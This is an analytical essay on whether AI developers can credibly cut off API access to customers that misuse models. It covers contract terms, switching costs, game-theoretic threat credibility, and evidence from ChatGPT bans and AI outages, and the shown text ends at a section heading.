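# How customer dependence erodes an AI developer's ability to withdraw access over misuse

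## How developers withdraw access, and how customers come to depend on it

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models under a published usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a model and forms part of each customer's contract. If a customer breaks the rules, the developer can withdraw access, meaning that it stops serving the customer in whole or in part. A suspension is a withdrawal that the developer intends to reverse and that leaves the contract in force, while a termination ends the contract. A developer can have the contractual right to do both and still lack an exit option, which is the practical ability to stop serving a particular customer. This may happen once the customer depends on the model, meaning that the customer would lose a great deal, for a long time, if the service stopped.

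Suppose an insurer uses one model for forty business processes, including sorting mail, drafting letters, checking invoices and answering brokers' questions. In one of them, the model decides claims, and the insurer sends out the refusals without anyone reading them first. This may be legal where the insurer operates, but it breaks Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which requires a qualified person to review a model's decision on an insurance claim before the insurer acts on it, unless the decision is to pay. If the developer found out, it would want to stop only that process. If it could not separate that process from the other thirty-nine, it would have to either stop all forty or let the refusals continue. The insurer can work this out too, and may conclude that it can ignore a warning from the developer.

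### The ways of withdrawing access

Developers can take several steps short of ending the contract, and each requires different legal and engineering work. They exercise much of their control through API keys, the secret codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the developer's servers.

| Step | What the customer loses | What the developer needs in the contract | What the developer needs technically |
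|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Everything that runs under the account | A right to suspend for breach | Control of the account, and a way to recognize the same customer under a new name |
| Revoking keys | Only the software that uses those keys | A right to suspend part of the service | A separate key for each process |
| Removing one feature or model | That feature or model; the rest keeps working | A right to suspend part of the service | Permissions that it can set customer by customer |
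| Refusing new versions | Nothing at first, then ground against competitors, and finally the service itself when the old version retires | No promise of future models | A release list that can leave a customer out |
| Not renewing | Everything, on a date known in advance | Notice before the renewal date | The means to shut off access when the term ends |
| Terminating | Everything, and the contract with it | An uncured breach, or a right to leave without cause | The same control as for blocking an account |

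Blocking a whole account is the simplest of these to carry out, and the least selective. Stopping one process among forty takes preparation, because the insurer must have given that process its own key or account before any dispute began. Sometimes the customer can block part of the access itself. OpenAI's *Service terms* note that a business customer's administrators may be able to suspend individual ChatGPT users.

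A developer can remove a model very quickly. At 5:21pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order to stop any foreign national from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer and leaving its other models untouched. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The episode is poor evidence of how a withdrawal affects dependent customers, because hardly anyone could have built much on Fable 5 by then. Anthropic had released it only three days before the order, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026).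 Anthropic was also obeying the law, which is easier to defend than withdrawing a model on its own judgment.

### What the standard terms allow

Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. It now has three parts: prohibitions that apply to everyone, such as bans on weapons development and tracking people without their consent; extra requirements for high-risk uses, including the insurer's; and guidelines for particular products, such as consumer chatbots. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. The references to warning and limiting are new, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. They matter a little because they set out milder steps that a developer can take before suspending access.

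The policy is backed by Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated June 17, 2025 in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* and still current in November 2026. Anthropic may suspend "any portion or all" of the service if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is violating the usage policy. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, though not necessarily in advance, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer has cured the problem. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. Termination takes longer because Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, whether it is terminating for a material breach, which the customer can cure in that time, or for no stated reason. It can terminate immediately only if the law prohibits the service.

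The terms exclude damages for lost profits and for the cost of substitute services, and cap most other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under the contract, the customer therefore bears nearly all the financial loss from a cut-off. The terms also provide that a delay in using a right does not waive it, and that using part of a right does not waive the rest. Anthropic could warn the insurer, wait, suspend one process, and still suspend the other thirty-nine later, although the insurer may well draw its own conclusions from the delay.

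OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025) allows a milder first step. If one end user breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may suspend the user itself if the customer does not act promptly. It may limit or suspend the customer's whole access when the law or a security emergency requires it, or when the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep the restriction narrow in security emergencies but not for policy violations, so the insurer could not rely on that promise. OpenAI will cooperate in restoring access once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem.

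Under the same text, OpenAI can terminate only if the customer fails to cure a material breach within 30 days, becomes insolvent or closes. Unlike Anthropic, it has no general right to terminate for convenience, so it would otherwise have to wait for the renewal date and give 30 days' notice. A customer that loses its contract over a breach immediately owes the rest of any minimum spending commitment, which offsets some of OpenAI's lost revenue and adds to the customer's losses. The version in force in 2026 is dated January 1, 2026. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists three grounds for suspension that closely match the older ones: a legal requirement, a violation, and the need to prevent harm.

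Google's position differs because it sells cloud services as well as models. In *Abuse monitoring*, its 2025 documentation for business customers of its AI models, Google warns that customers may lose access to Vertex AI (its platform for such models) "or Google Cloud services" if abuse is severe or recurring, or if they fail to address it. A customer that keeps its databases and websites on Google Cloud could therefore lose access to those too.

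These terms apply to customers who accept the standard contract. Large buyers often negotiate their own terms, and Anthropic's policy expressly allows contracts that tailor the use restrictions to certain government customers.

### Five links between a breach and a lasting withdrawal

The standard terms give developers ample legal room to suspend access, but a threat to withdraw it over misuse requires more. The developer must see the misuse, attribute it to a particular customer and process, decide to act, be able to cut off access, and make the cutoff last when the same model or a similar one is on sale elsewhere. The threat fails if any of these five steps fails, so moderate weaknesses add up. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed about 59 percent of the time.

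How much a developer can see of a customer's use depends first on where the model runs. In a hosted deployment, the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the provider can monitor the customer's prompts. Google, for example, stores flagged prompts for up to 30 days, and authorized employees may examine them and ask the customer to explain. Customers can ask to opt out of this logging. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 and admitted that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers." Customers therefore bargain over monitoring, and the biggest ones presumably get the best terms. In a customer-controlled deployment, the customer runs the model in its own environment, and the developer may see nothing.

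Even full logs would not settle the insurer's case. They would show the model's rulings on claims, but not whether a claims handler read each ruling before the letter went out, because that happens in the insurer's offices. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use of the service, which helps if the customer answers truthfully.

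Misuse gets harder to trace as use spreads. Forty processes that share one key reach the developer as a single stream of requests, and a company that resells the model may stand between the developer and the person misusing it. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because, as The Hacker News explained, Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user. A blog post for software developers, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites reports of a smaller case, in which a company lost access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, across its whole organization. Those reports are thin evidence, but they fit the pattern of broad cutoffs when a provider cannot tell users apart.

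Someone at the developer must then decide whether to withdraw access. The legal threshold is low, since Anthropic's documents require only suspicion or reasonable belief. The commercial and human threshold may be much higher, because the developer gives up revenue, invites a public quarrel, and may cause collateral harm, meaning damage to people who had no part in the misuse, such as policyholders waiting for a payment that one of the other thirty-nine processes would have made. Whether a developer would rationally withdraw access is a question for formal analysis. Anthropic has reduced one part of the harm by requiring that machinery driven by its models, if it could injure people, stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to the service.

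A developer's ability to carry out a decision to withdraw access depends partly on where the model runs. A developer that hosts the model can shut off an account itself, but one that has delivered the model into the customer's environment may need the customer's help to remove it, which a customer in breach has little reason to give. A court could also delay the withdrawal. Anthropic's terms send most disputes to arbitration but let either side seek equitable relief, which includes court orders to do or stop doing something. A customer facing a ruinous cut-off could therefore ask a judge to keep the service running until the dispute is resolved.

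The last link is what the customer does after losing access. The customer might open a new account, or reach the same model through a cloud company or a reseller. Anthropic's usage policy covers customers who come by those routes, and it forbids evading a ban with another account or giving access to someone Anthropic has banned. But a contract cannot stop the customer from going to a competitor. While the US Department of War was in dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, OpenAI published its own terms with the department in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). If a competitor will serve the forbidden use, withdrawal moves the misuse elsewhere, with some disruption to the customer. That is less than the developer hoped for, though withdrawal may still be worth doing for the delay or on principle.

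### How dependence builds

The insurer began with one process and built up to forty. Each one it added raised its switching cost, which is the money, time and performance it would lose by moving to another supplier.

Staff start by writing prompts for the model and adjusting the wording until the results are good enough. They also assemble tests, perhaps a few hundred old letters with the right answers attached, and set the pass mark based on what this model can do. A different model will follow some instructions better and misread others, so switching models means rewriting prompts and rerunning tests for every process. That is a modest job for one process, but a customer with forty, some using prompts written by people who have since left, has to budget for it as a project.

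Next the insurer connects the model to its policy database, its payment system and its email. Each connection needs permissions and code, which engineers write around the way one model requests data and reports errors. Once the model can act in those systems as well as read from them, a mistake while switching to another model could send a payment to the wrong person. The insurer will therefore want to run the old and new models side by side for a while, which it can do only if the old service is still on.

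An insurer that switches developers also needs new approvals. Its security team reviews the supplier, its lawyers agree data-protection terms, and its regulator may want to know about the arrangement. Each approval covers only the supplier reviewed. OpenAI, for instance, bars customers from putting protected health information (roughly, US patient records) through its services until they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. An insurer that has such an agreement with one developer needs another with the new developer before it can move the processes that use this information. More engineers can speed up the rewriting of prompts, but they do little to speed up legal review.

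The insurer may then sell what it has built. Anthropic's terms permit customers to use its models in their own products, and a broker that buys the insurer's claims tool comes to depend on a developer it has no contract with. Large technology contractors do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, will build products on Claude for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector, and that DXC Technology, another IT services company, will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Withdrawing access from such a contractor would affect companies that have broken no rules and may not know which model they are using.

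Habits change last and are probably the hardest to reverse. Tata also plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its own employees across 56 countries. People who use a model every day stop practicing the work it does for them, and their employer stops hiring for it. In its first year with the model, the insurer can still fall back on the manual procedure, but after five years the people who knew it may have retired.

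These layers can tie a customer to different things, which determines which kind of withdrawal would hurt. Prompts and tests tie the insurer mainly to one model. Removing that model hurts, but another from the same developer can often replace it under the same contract, as was the case for Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Approvals, contracts and many of the connections tie the insurer to one developer. This dependence is what makes blocking the insurer's account harmful, and a customer can reduce it by keeping a second supplier approved and tested. Lost skills and unfilled posts tie the insurer to AI in general. A company in that position cannot go back to manual work, but it may be able to switch developers easily, in which case no single developer has much hold over it. A customer's dependence on AI is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular developer's threat to withdraw access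 has any force. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, written for the customer-service trade, that the June shutdown pushed businesses to examine their own exposure.

### Two opposed intuitions

One common view is that dependence gives the supplier power. The insurer cannot do without the model, so it will obey the developer's rules, and the more deeply it integrates the model, the more it will tolerate to keep the service. On this view, the customer needs protection because it has given a private company the power to shut down its operations, under terms that let the company act on a reasonable belief and pay nothing for the damage. The developer might misjudge the facts, or change its policy after the customer has built on the model, which under Anthropic's terms requires 30 days' notice.

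The opposite view is that dependence makes the developer afraid to withdraw access. A customer that runs forty processes on the developer's model pays a large bill. If that customer is an insurer and losing access stops its claims department, policyholders suffer and newspapers will name the developer. On this view, small customers lose access over minor violations, while a deeply integrated customer gets repeated warning calls and learns that no penalty follows.

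Each view starts from something true, because integration makes a cut-off more damaging for both sides. The customer would lose more, which gives it a reason to comply. The developer would lose more revenue and cause more collateral harm, which gives it a reason to hold back. Integration also has mixed effects on the five links. Shared keys and negotiated exemptions from logging make misuse harder to see and attribute, while high switching costs make a withdrawal last longer if it comes, since the customer cannot quickly go elsewhere. Which effect is larger depends on how fast each side's losses grow and what each believes about the other.

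## Working out whether a threat to withdraw is credible

A developer's threat to withdraw access is credible if the customer expects that the developer will find it worth carrying out when the time comes. Economists and political scientists have studied such threats since the 1950s, mostly in wars, strikes and trade. Their work helps distinguish cases where dependence strengthens a threat from cases where it weakens one.

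### Threats that would hurt both sides

Some threats are only announcements of what the threatener would do anyway. For example, a shop that promises to match any price cut by a competitor would have its own reasons to match it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) contrasts these with threats to do something that would hurt both sides, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages. The threatener has no reason to carry out such a threat, before the event or after it, and hopes that making it will be enough.

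A developer's threat to withdraw access from a small customer is usually credible, since the developer loses less by closing a small account than by serving someone who breaks the rules. The insurer with forty processes is a harder case, because the developer may lose more by suspending its account than by putting up with the misuse.

The economist Reinhard Selten turned this into a formal test, which Econlib, an online economics library, dates to 1965. Suppose the developer announces that it will cut off any insurer that misuses its model, and the insurer believes this and complies. Neither has a reason to change course given what the other plans to do, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But it is stable only because the developer never has to carry out its threat. Selten's test, called subgame perfection, is whether the developer would still choose to cut off the insurer once the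 misuse had happened. If doing so would then leave the developer worse off, the insurer can foresee that the developer will back down, so the threat is not credible. Selten explained in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that he had introduced the idea to exclude irrational plans for parts of a game that play never reaches.

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so Schelling saw no harm in a very large one unless its size made people disbelieve it, as they might disbelieve a threat of prison for overstaying at a parking meter. A threat can also be credible without hurting the target more than the threatener. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove the common claim that it must hurt the target more. The developer could lose more than the insurer from a suspension and still be credible, provided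 that it would lose even more by backing down.

### Dependence as a source of power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, a classic sociology paper, Emerson (1962) proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B values the goals that A helps it reach, and falls with how easily B can reach them some other way. By this measure, the developer gains power with each process the insurer adds and loses some with each alternative supplier the insurer approves.

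Emerson also held that equal dependence does not cancel out. Two parties who need each other badly have more power over each other than two who barely need each other, even though both relationships are equal. This fits both of the opposed intuitions about integration, because the insurer's growing bill gives it power over the developer too. According to Emerson, the weaker party can improve its position in four ways. It can want less of what the other provides (the insurer might keep some processes manual), find other sources (approve a second supplier), raise the other's stake in the relationship (become a customer whose name the developer likes to advertise), or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn (negotiate through an industry group).

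The economist Albert Hirschman had made a similar argument about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Eichengreen credits the book with founding the study of trade as an instrument of power (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*). He starts with what Hirschman called the influence effect: a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partner more than itself.

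*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) disputes that such an imbalance gives the less dependent side political influence. That side can use its advantage to get a better price, but once it has, it can obtain a political concession only by giving back some of the economic gain. It will make that trade only if both sides end up better off. The same reasoning suggests that a developer weakens its own threat when it raises its price towards the customer's switching cost. If losing the model would cost the insurer $200m and the developer charges an extra $195m for keeping it, withdrawal would leave the insurer only $5m worse off. Wagner's objection has less force against rules that were in the contract from the start, which the insurer accepted along with the price, than against restrictions the developer adds after the insurer has built on the model.

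### Hold-up after a specific investment

Before building on a model, the insurer also has to consider that the developer might threaten withdrawal to extract more money. Economists call this hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment costs $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can push the rate down to just above $3,500, and the owner would still do better to accept than to switch to the other publisher. The owner therefore has $2,000 a day at risk, even if there was open competition when the two sides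 signed.

The owner can pressure the publisher too. A newspaper with no other press at hand may miss an edition if its press stops, so the owner can demand more money and blame the stoppage on a breakdown. Klein and colleagues held that even a threat to remove the press is credible, although it is illegal and a court might forbid it, because a stoppage would hurt the publisher almost at once. Under Selten's test, the owner's losses matter as well. On these figures, the owner loses $4,000 in income after running costs for each idle day, which may be bearable in a short dispute but could be ruinous in a long one. A developer can likewise withstand a short suspension more easily than a termination.

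Klein and colleagues noticed that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, because a book can wait for another printer. The insurer's exposure likewise depends on how long each process can stop. If drafting letters can wait a week, staff have time to find another way to do it, but they have no such time when a live payment system stops.

The risk of hold-up gives honest customers a reason to resist strong powers of withdrawal. To the insurer, a developer that alleges a breach of the usage policy just before a renewal may look much like a press owner who alleges a breakdown. Customers who fear this will build less on any one model, or pay for standby capacity they would not otherwise need. Either response leaves the customer worse off, even if the developer never abuses its power.

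The insurer and the developer can each protect the other by pledging something of value, which economists call a hostage. The insurer could put up a bond that it forfeits for proven misuse, and the developer could promise compensation for a wrongful suspension. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observed that commitments and threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments, but commitments are reciprocal and protect a relationship, whereas threats are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage.

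### A model of the two decisions

Once it has detected misuse, the developer will withdraw access if:

harm and liability avoided + value of being known to enforce > lost revenue + collateral harm + litigation + retaliation

Each term is the developer's estimate of what it would gain or lose. Collateral harm counts to the extent that the developer cares about the people affected, or would be hurt by their losses in some other way.

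The customer will comply if:

q × p × D > G

G is the customer's gain from misuse, q is the chance that the developer detects the misuse, p is the chance that the developer withdraws access after detecting it, and D is the customer's loss if access is withdrawn. The customer cannot observe p and has to guess it. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) recommends that players do something similar in games generally, by putting a subjective probability on every later choice and working backwards.

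The figures below are illustrative. Three customers could each gain $3m from misuse, which the developer has an even chance of detecting (q = 0.5). The customers differ only in how deeply they have integrated the model.

| Integration | Customer's loss (D) | Chance of withdrawal (p) | Expected loss (q × p × D) | Does it exceed $3m? | Chance of withdrawal needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
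| Shallow | $2m | 0.9 | $0.9m | No | Impossible: even certainty gives only $1m |
| Medium | $20m | 0.5 | $5m | Yes | Above 0.3 |
| Deep | $200m | 0.02 | $2m | No | Above 0.03 |

The developer becomes less likely to withdraw access because doing so would cost it more. Suppose acting on the misuse is always worth about $10m to the developer, including the effect on its reputation. If withdrawing access would cost the developer $1m, the customer can be nearly sure that it will act. If the cost is around $10m, the decision could go either way. At $100m, the customer would expect to lose access only if it had badly misjudged the developer.

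Only the medium customer complies. The shallow customer expects the developer to withdraw access but would lose too little to care, while the deep customer would lose a great deal but does not expect withdrawal. Between shallow and medium integration, the customer's loss rises tenfold while the chance of withdrawal falls by less than half, so dependence strengthens the threat. Between medium and deep, the loss again rises tenfold, but the chance falls to a twenty-fifth, so dependence weakens the threat. Dependence erodes deterrence only where the chance of withdrawal falls by a larger factor than the customer's loss grows.

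The deeply dependent customer is also less free to ignore the threat than the table suggests. If it put the chance of withdrawal at 4 percent instead of 2, its expected loss would be $4m and it would comply. Few companies can tell those two probabilities apart. The threat of full withdrawal can therefore still deter a deeply dependent customer, unless that customer is almost certain the developer won't carry it out.

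Whether a threat deters misuse depends as much on the chance of detection as on the developer's willingness to act. If the medium customer negotiated an exemption from logging that cut the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.25, its expected loss would fall to $2.5m and the threat would no longer deter it, even though the developer was just as willing to act.

The conclusion that the deep customer escapes depends on four assumptions, namely that the developer must cut off everything or nothing, that nobody else learns much from what the developer does, that the customer can read the developer's interests accurately, and that the developer is free to back down when the time comes. Slantchev groups the ways of gaining credibility into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A developer can use versions of all three.

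### Cutting off part of the service

Suppose the developer can cut off a part of the deep customer's service that is worth $20m to the customer, and there is a 0.6 chance that it will do so after detecting misuse. The customer's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.6 × $20m = $6m, twice what it would gain, so the threat deters misuse again. The threatened loss is a tenth as large as before, but the developer is thirty times as likely to impose it.

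The developer is more likely to carry out a threat to withdraw only part of the customer's access. If that part includes the misuse, withdrawing it prevents as much harm as blocking the whole account would, but the developer keeps most of its revenue and most policyholders notice nothing.

Suspending only the offending process may be too mild a penalty, though. If the $200m loss were spread evenly over the insurer's forty processes, each would be worth $5m. Even if suspension were certain after detection, the expected loss would be only $2.5m, less than the $3m gain, so the developer would stop the harm but not deter it. If the chance of suspension after detection were 0.6, the suspended processes would have to be worth more than $10m in total. The developer would then need to suspend at least three, and the insurer could fairly object that two of them had broken no rules. If the developer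 instead suspended the claims process early enough to deprive the insurer of the $3m gain as well, certain suspension after detection would bring an expected loss of $4m, which would deter the insurer without suspending any other process.

Schelling used foreign aid to illustrate the general case for making threats in small steps. A recipient may not believe a threat to end aid altogether, because the donor would suffer too. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, the donor may be able to prove it with a few small cuts that do little damage. The method works only if both the offense and the punishment can be divided into small parts.

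Customers can also use small steps. Schelling pointed out that if retaliation comes only "in the large economy size", the other side can proceed in increments too small to justify it. If a developer can only block whole accounts, an insurer might skip the review of refused claims under $100, then under $500, and then altogether. A developer that can also impose small penalties can respond to the first step.

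The developer can also start gently and increase the pressure. Schelling noted that landlords find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. The landlord takes a minor hostile step first, and the tenant then decides how long to hold out. A developer that halves the speed of one process, and slows it further each week, puts the insurer in a position similar to the tenant's.

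### Reputation and repeated dealings

A developer that serves thousands of customers may withdraw access from one partly to influence the others. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist settling out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect for the next accident. In the illustrative case, full withdrawal from the deep customer costs the developer $100m and brings it $10m. If a visible withdrawal also prevented $0.5m of harm at each other customer it deterred from misuse, it would be worthwhile if it deterred more than 180 of them.

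Enforcing against one customer makes the threat more credible to others only if they know about it. Schelling stressed that people can stake their reputation only on things their audience can see, so a developer that settles every dispute confidentially gains little. The case must also resemble theirs. An insurer with forty processes that depend on the developer learns almost nothing from seeing it block ten thousand small accounts, because blocking them loses the developer little revenue. Enforcement could even hurt the developer if customers mistake it for hold-up, an attempt to exploit a customer's dependence for better terms, since they may then decide to depend on a different supplier.

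Selten's chain-store paradox poses a deeper difficulty. A chain has shops in twenty towns and faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. Fighting a newcomer costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it would fight only to deter later competitors. In the last town there are none left to deter, so it shares. Everyone can work this out, which makes fighting in the nineteenth town pointless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten himself thought deterrence plausible even though the formal analysis did not support it, as Trockel (1986) recounts. The argument depends on a known last case, which a developer with renewable contracts and a steady flow of new customers does not have. It applies better to a single customer that has already given notice, since the developer has no future business with that customer to protect.

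When a developer and a customer deal with each other repeatedly, the customer can also judge the developer's threats by how it has acted before. Early on, when an insurer runs only five processes on the model, the developer can show resolve at little loss by briefly suspending one. But the reputation this earns may fade over the years. The insurer knows that each process it adds gives the developer more to lose by withdrawing access, so it might comply for years and start misusing the model only once it is deeply integrated.

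### A customer unsure of the developer's resolve

Doubt alone can restore deterrence. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that it can make a reputation for fighting worth building in the chain-store game. If competitors suspect that the chain might be the sort that always fights, even an ordinary chain gains by fighting early to keep up that suspicion.

Suppose the deep customer sees a 5 percent chance that the developer always withdraws access when it detects misuse, and a 95 percent chance that it never does. The expected loss from misuse is 0.5 × 0.05 × $200m = $5m, so the customer complies. Then an employee breaks the rules by accident, and nothing happens. The customer cannot tell whether the developer missed the breach or ignored it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the developer always withdraws access when it detects misuse falls to about 2.6 percent.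 This reduces the expected loss to about $2.6m, which is less than the customer would gain from misuse.

On these assumptions, an empty warning damages deterrence more than silence does. If the developer had telephoned to complain and then done nothing, the customer would have known that the developer had seen the breach and was not the strict kind. Real developers are not so neatly divided, and a warning that names a date and a consequence can still be useful if the developer follows through.

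### Rules that remove discretion

Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat. Once the misuse has happened, both sides would like to avoid the consequences, and a customer that sees a loophole will expect the developer to use it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms leave a lot of room for judgment, because they allow the developers to suspend access but don't require it.

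An automatic rule needs a visible trigger, even if the trigger is somewhat arbitrary. Schelling's example was a penalty for carrying weapons rather than for using them. The developer cannot see whether a claims handler reads the model's rulings, but it could require the handler's electronic sign-off with every refusal and program its system to suspend the process if the sign-offs stop. The insurer could fake them, but only by asking its employees to help deceive the developer.

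Automatic rules can also cut off compliant customers by mistake, which is the customer's strongest argument against them. A threat deters misuse only to the extent that the customer expects to lose more by misusing the model than by complying. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of wrongly cutting off a compliant customer, the deep customer faces an expected loss of $2m even when it behaves. That equals its expected loss for misuse in the table, so the threat gives it no reason to comply. If only the $20m part is at stake, the same error rate costs a compliant customer $0.2m, against $6m for misuse. Automation therefore suits small, reversible cuts, and few deeply integrated customers would sign a contract that let software shut down everything.

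Paying some of the costs of withdrawal in advance also makes the threat more credible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff who has already paid the lawyer has less left to spend on a trial, so the threat to go to trial is easier to believe. Similarly, a developer that has already built the tools for a partial suspension and prepared its legal case has fewer costs left when it learns of the misuse.

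A bond would deter misuse at even lower cost. Collecting one costs the developer little, so the customer might reasonably put the chance of losing it after detection at 0.9. A bond of $7m would then mean an expected loss of $3.15m, slightly more than the gain from misuse, without interrupting anyone's service. The developer would have a motive to invent breaches if it kept the money, so a neutral party would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. Even then the arrangement might not hold. Schelling warned that the parties can often persuade a third party to release them from a commitment, and a large customer might, for example, make waiving the bond a condition of renewal.

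### When each side depends on the other

A customer that provides a large share of the developer's revenue can respond to a partial suspension by threatening to take all its business elsewhere. Selten's test applies to that threat too. Leaving would cost the deep customer the same $200m as a full withdrawal, so it is unlikely to leave over the loss of $20m. It can more credibly threaten to retaliate in small steps, such as giving its next project to a competitor. Where dependence is mutual, neither side can easily threaten a complete break and most of the bargaining is over small losses, which puts a developer that can impose only a complete break at a disadvantage.

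The customer may even gain from being helpless. Schelling pointed out that when one party can no longer prevent damage to both, the responsibility for preventing it falls to the other. He borrowed Walter Lippmann's comparison to a jewelry store's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar. An insurer that has let its manual procedures lapse has similar protection. If the developer suspends its account, policyholders will go unpaid, and the insurer can truthfully say it has no other way to pay them.

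Keeping a second supplier ready has the opposite effect. It might cut the insurer's loss in a full withdrawal from $200m to $20m, but it would also spare the policyholders, which would make the developer more willing to withdraw access. If the chance of withdrawal rose to 0.5, as for the medium customer, the threat would deter again. The backup would also protect the insurer against a mistaken or abusive withdrawal, so both sides have some reason to want it. But the developer should not want switching to be too easy, because if the insurer could switch in an afternoon and lose only $2m, even certain withdrawal would not outweigh a $3m gain.

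## Estimating what a cut-off would cost each side

The $200m that suspension would cost the deeply integrated insurer and the $100m it would cost the developer were both assumptions. Applying the model of credible threats to a real customer requires estimating both figures, along with the collateral harm.

The customer's loss depends mostly on how many processes stop and for how long. Suppose ten of the insurer's forty processes have no fallback, and each costs it $0.5m for every day it is down. The other thirty can continue by hand or on another model, at an extra cost of $30,000 a day each. If the insurer needs 30 days to get everything running with a new supplier, the stopped processes cost it $150m and the others $27m. Moving costs another $23m, bringing the total to $200m. Restoring service in 10 days instead would cut the total to $82m. Finding a fallback for eight of the ten exposed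 processes would cut it to about $87m.

### What users lost in bans and outages

On March 31, 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on it, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in countries without a ban, using hourly records from GitHub, a site where people store and publish code. The two groups had behaved much alike on the working days before the ban. Italian output then fell by about half for two working days before recovering. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose in Italy, which may help explain the recovery.

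A year later, the same economists reached a different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which separated experienced programmers from less experienced ones. The ban had no systematic effect on the experienced group's overall output, though it slightly reduced their routine work, such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. The difference between the two papers is a reason to distrust any estimate based on two days of data.

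*Beyond Code* (2025) covered a longer period. It matched open-source developers in Italy with similar ones elsewhere and estimated that the Italians were 6.4 percent less productive during the ban. Their productivity returned to its earlier level after the ban. If the insurer employs 500 programmers at $150,000 a year each, losing 6.4 percent of their output for a month would cost it about $0.4m, a tiny fraction of what it would lose from stopped processes. But in 2023 people mostly consulted ChatGPT in a separate window. Programmers who now hand whole tasks to a model would probably lose much more productivity.

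The best recent evidence comes from outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026. For 17 AI model developers, it contains 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours, totaling 2,586.5 hours. Wu compared the timing of these failures with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs compete to profit from small price differences. The blockchain records both the release of each new trading program and every trade it makes, so Wu could test separately whether outages slowed people writing the programs or the programs already running.

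On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of its normal level. It was at 66 percent two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual because they do not call a language model during a trade. A call takes seconds, and the programs have to act within milliseconds.

The insurer needs to sort its own processes the same way. If staff used the model to write a program that sorts the mail, the program will keep working after a cut-off, and only improvements to it will wait. If the program sends each letter to the model, the sorting will stop at once. An inventory that lists both programs as "uses AI" will exaggerate the loss from the first and may hide the loss from the second. Some assisted work falls in between. Wu cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that customer-support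 agents who had used an AI assistant for several months still worked faster during outages, apparently because they had learned from it.

Outages are an imperfect guide to withdrawals, however. The disruptions in Wu's registry lasted a little over three and a half hours on average, and users knew that the service would return, so many could wait. A customer that has lost its account has to start moving at once, without knowing whether it will get the account back. An outage also hits competitors that use the same developer, whereas a withdrawal leaves them running. Outage studies therefore probably understate the cost of a withdrawal. But a developer can give weeks of notice before a withdrawal, while an outage comes without warning. Wu also could not see which operators used which developer, or which ones switched during an outage, so the results average over operators with good fallbacks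 and operators with none.

### Moving to another model

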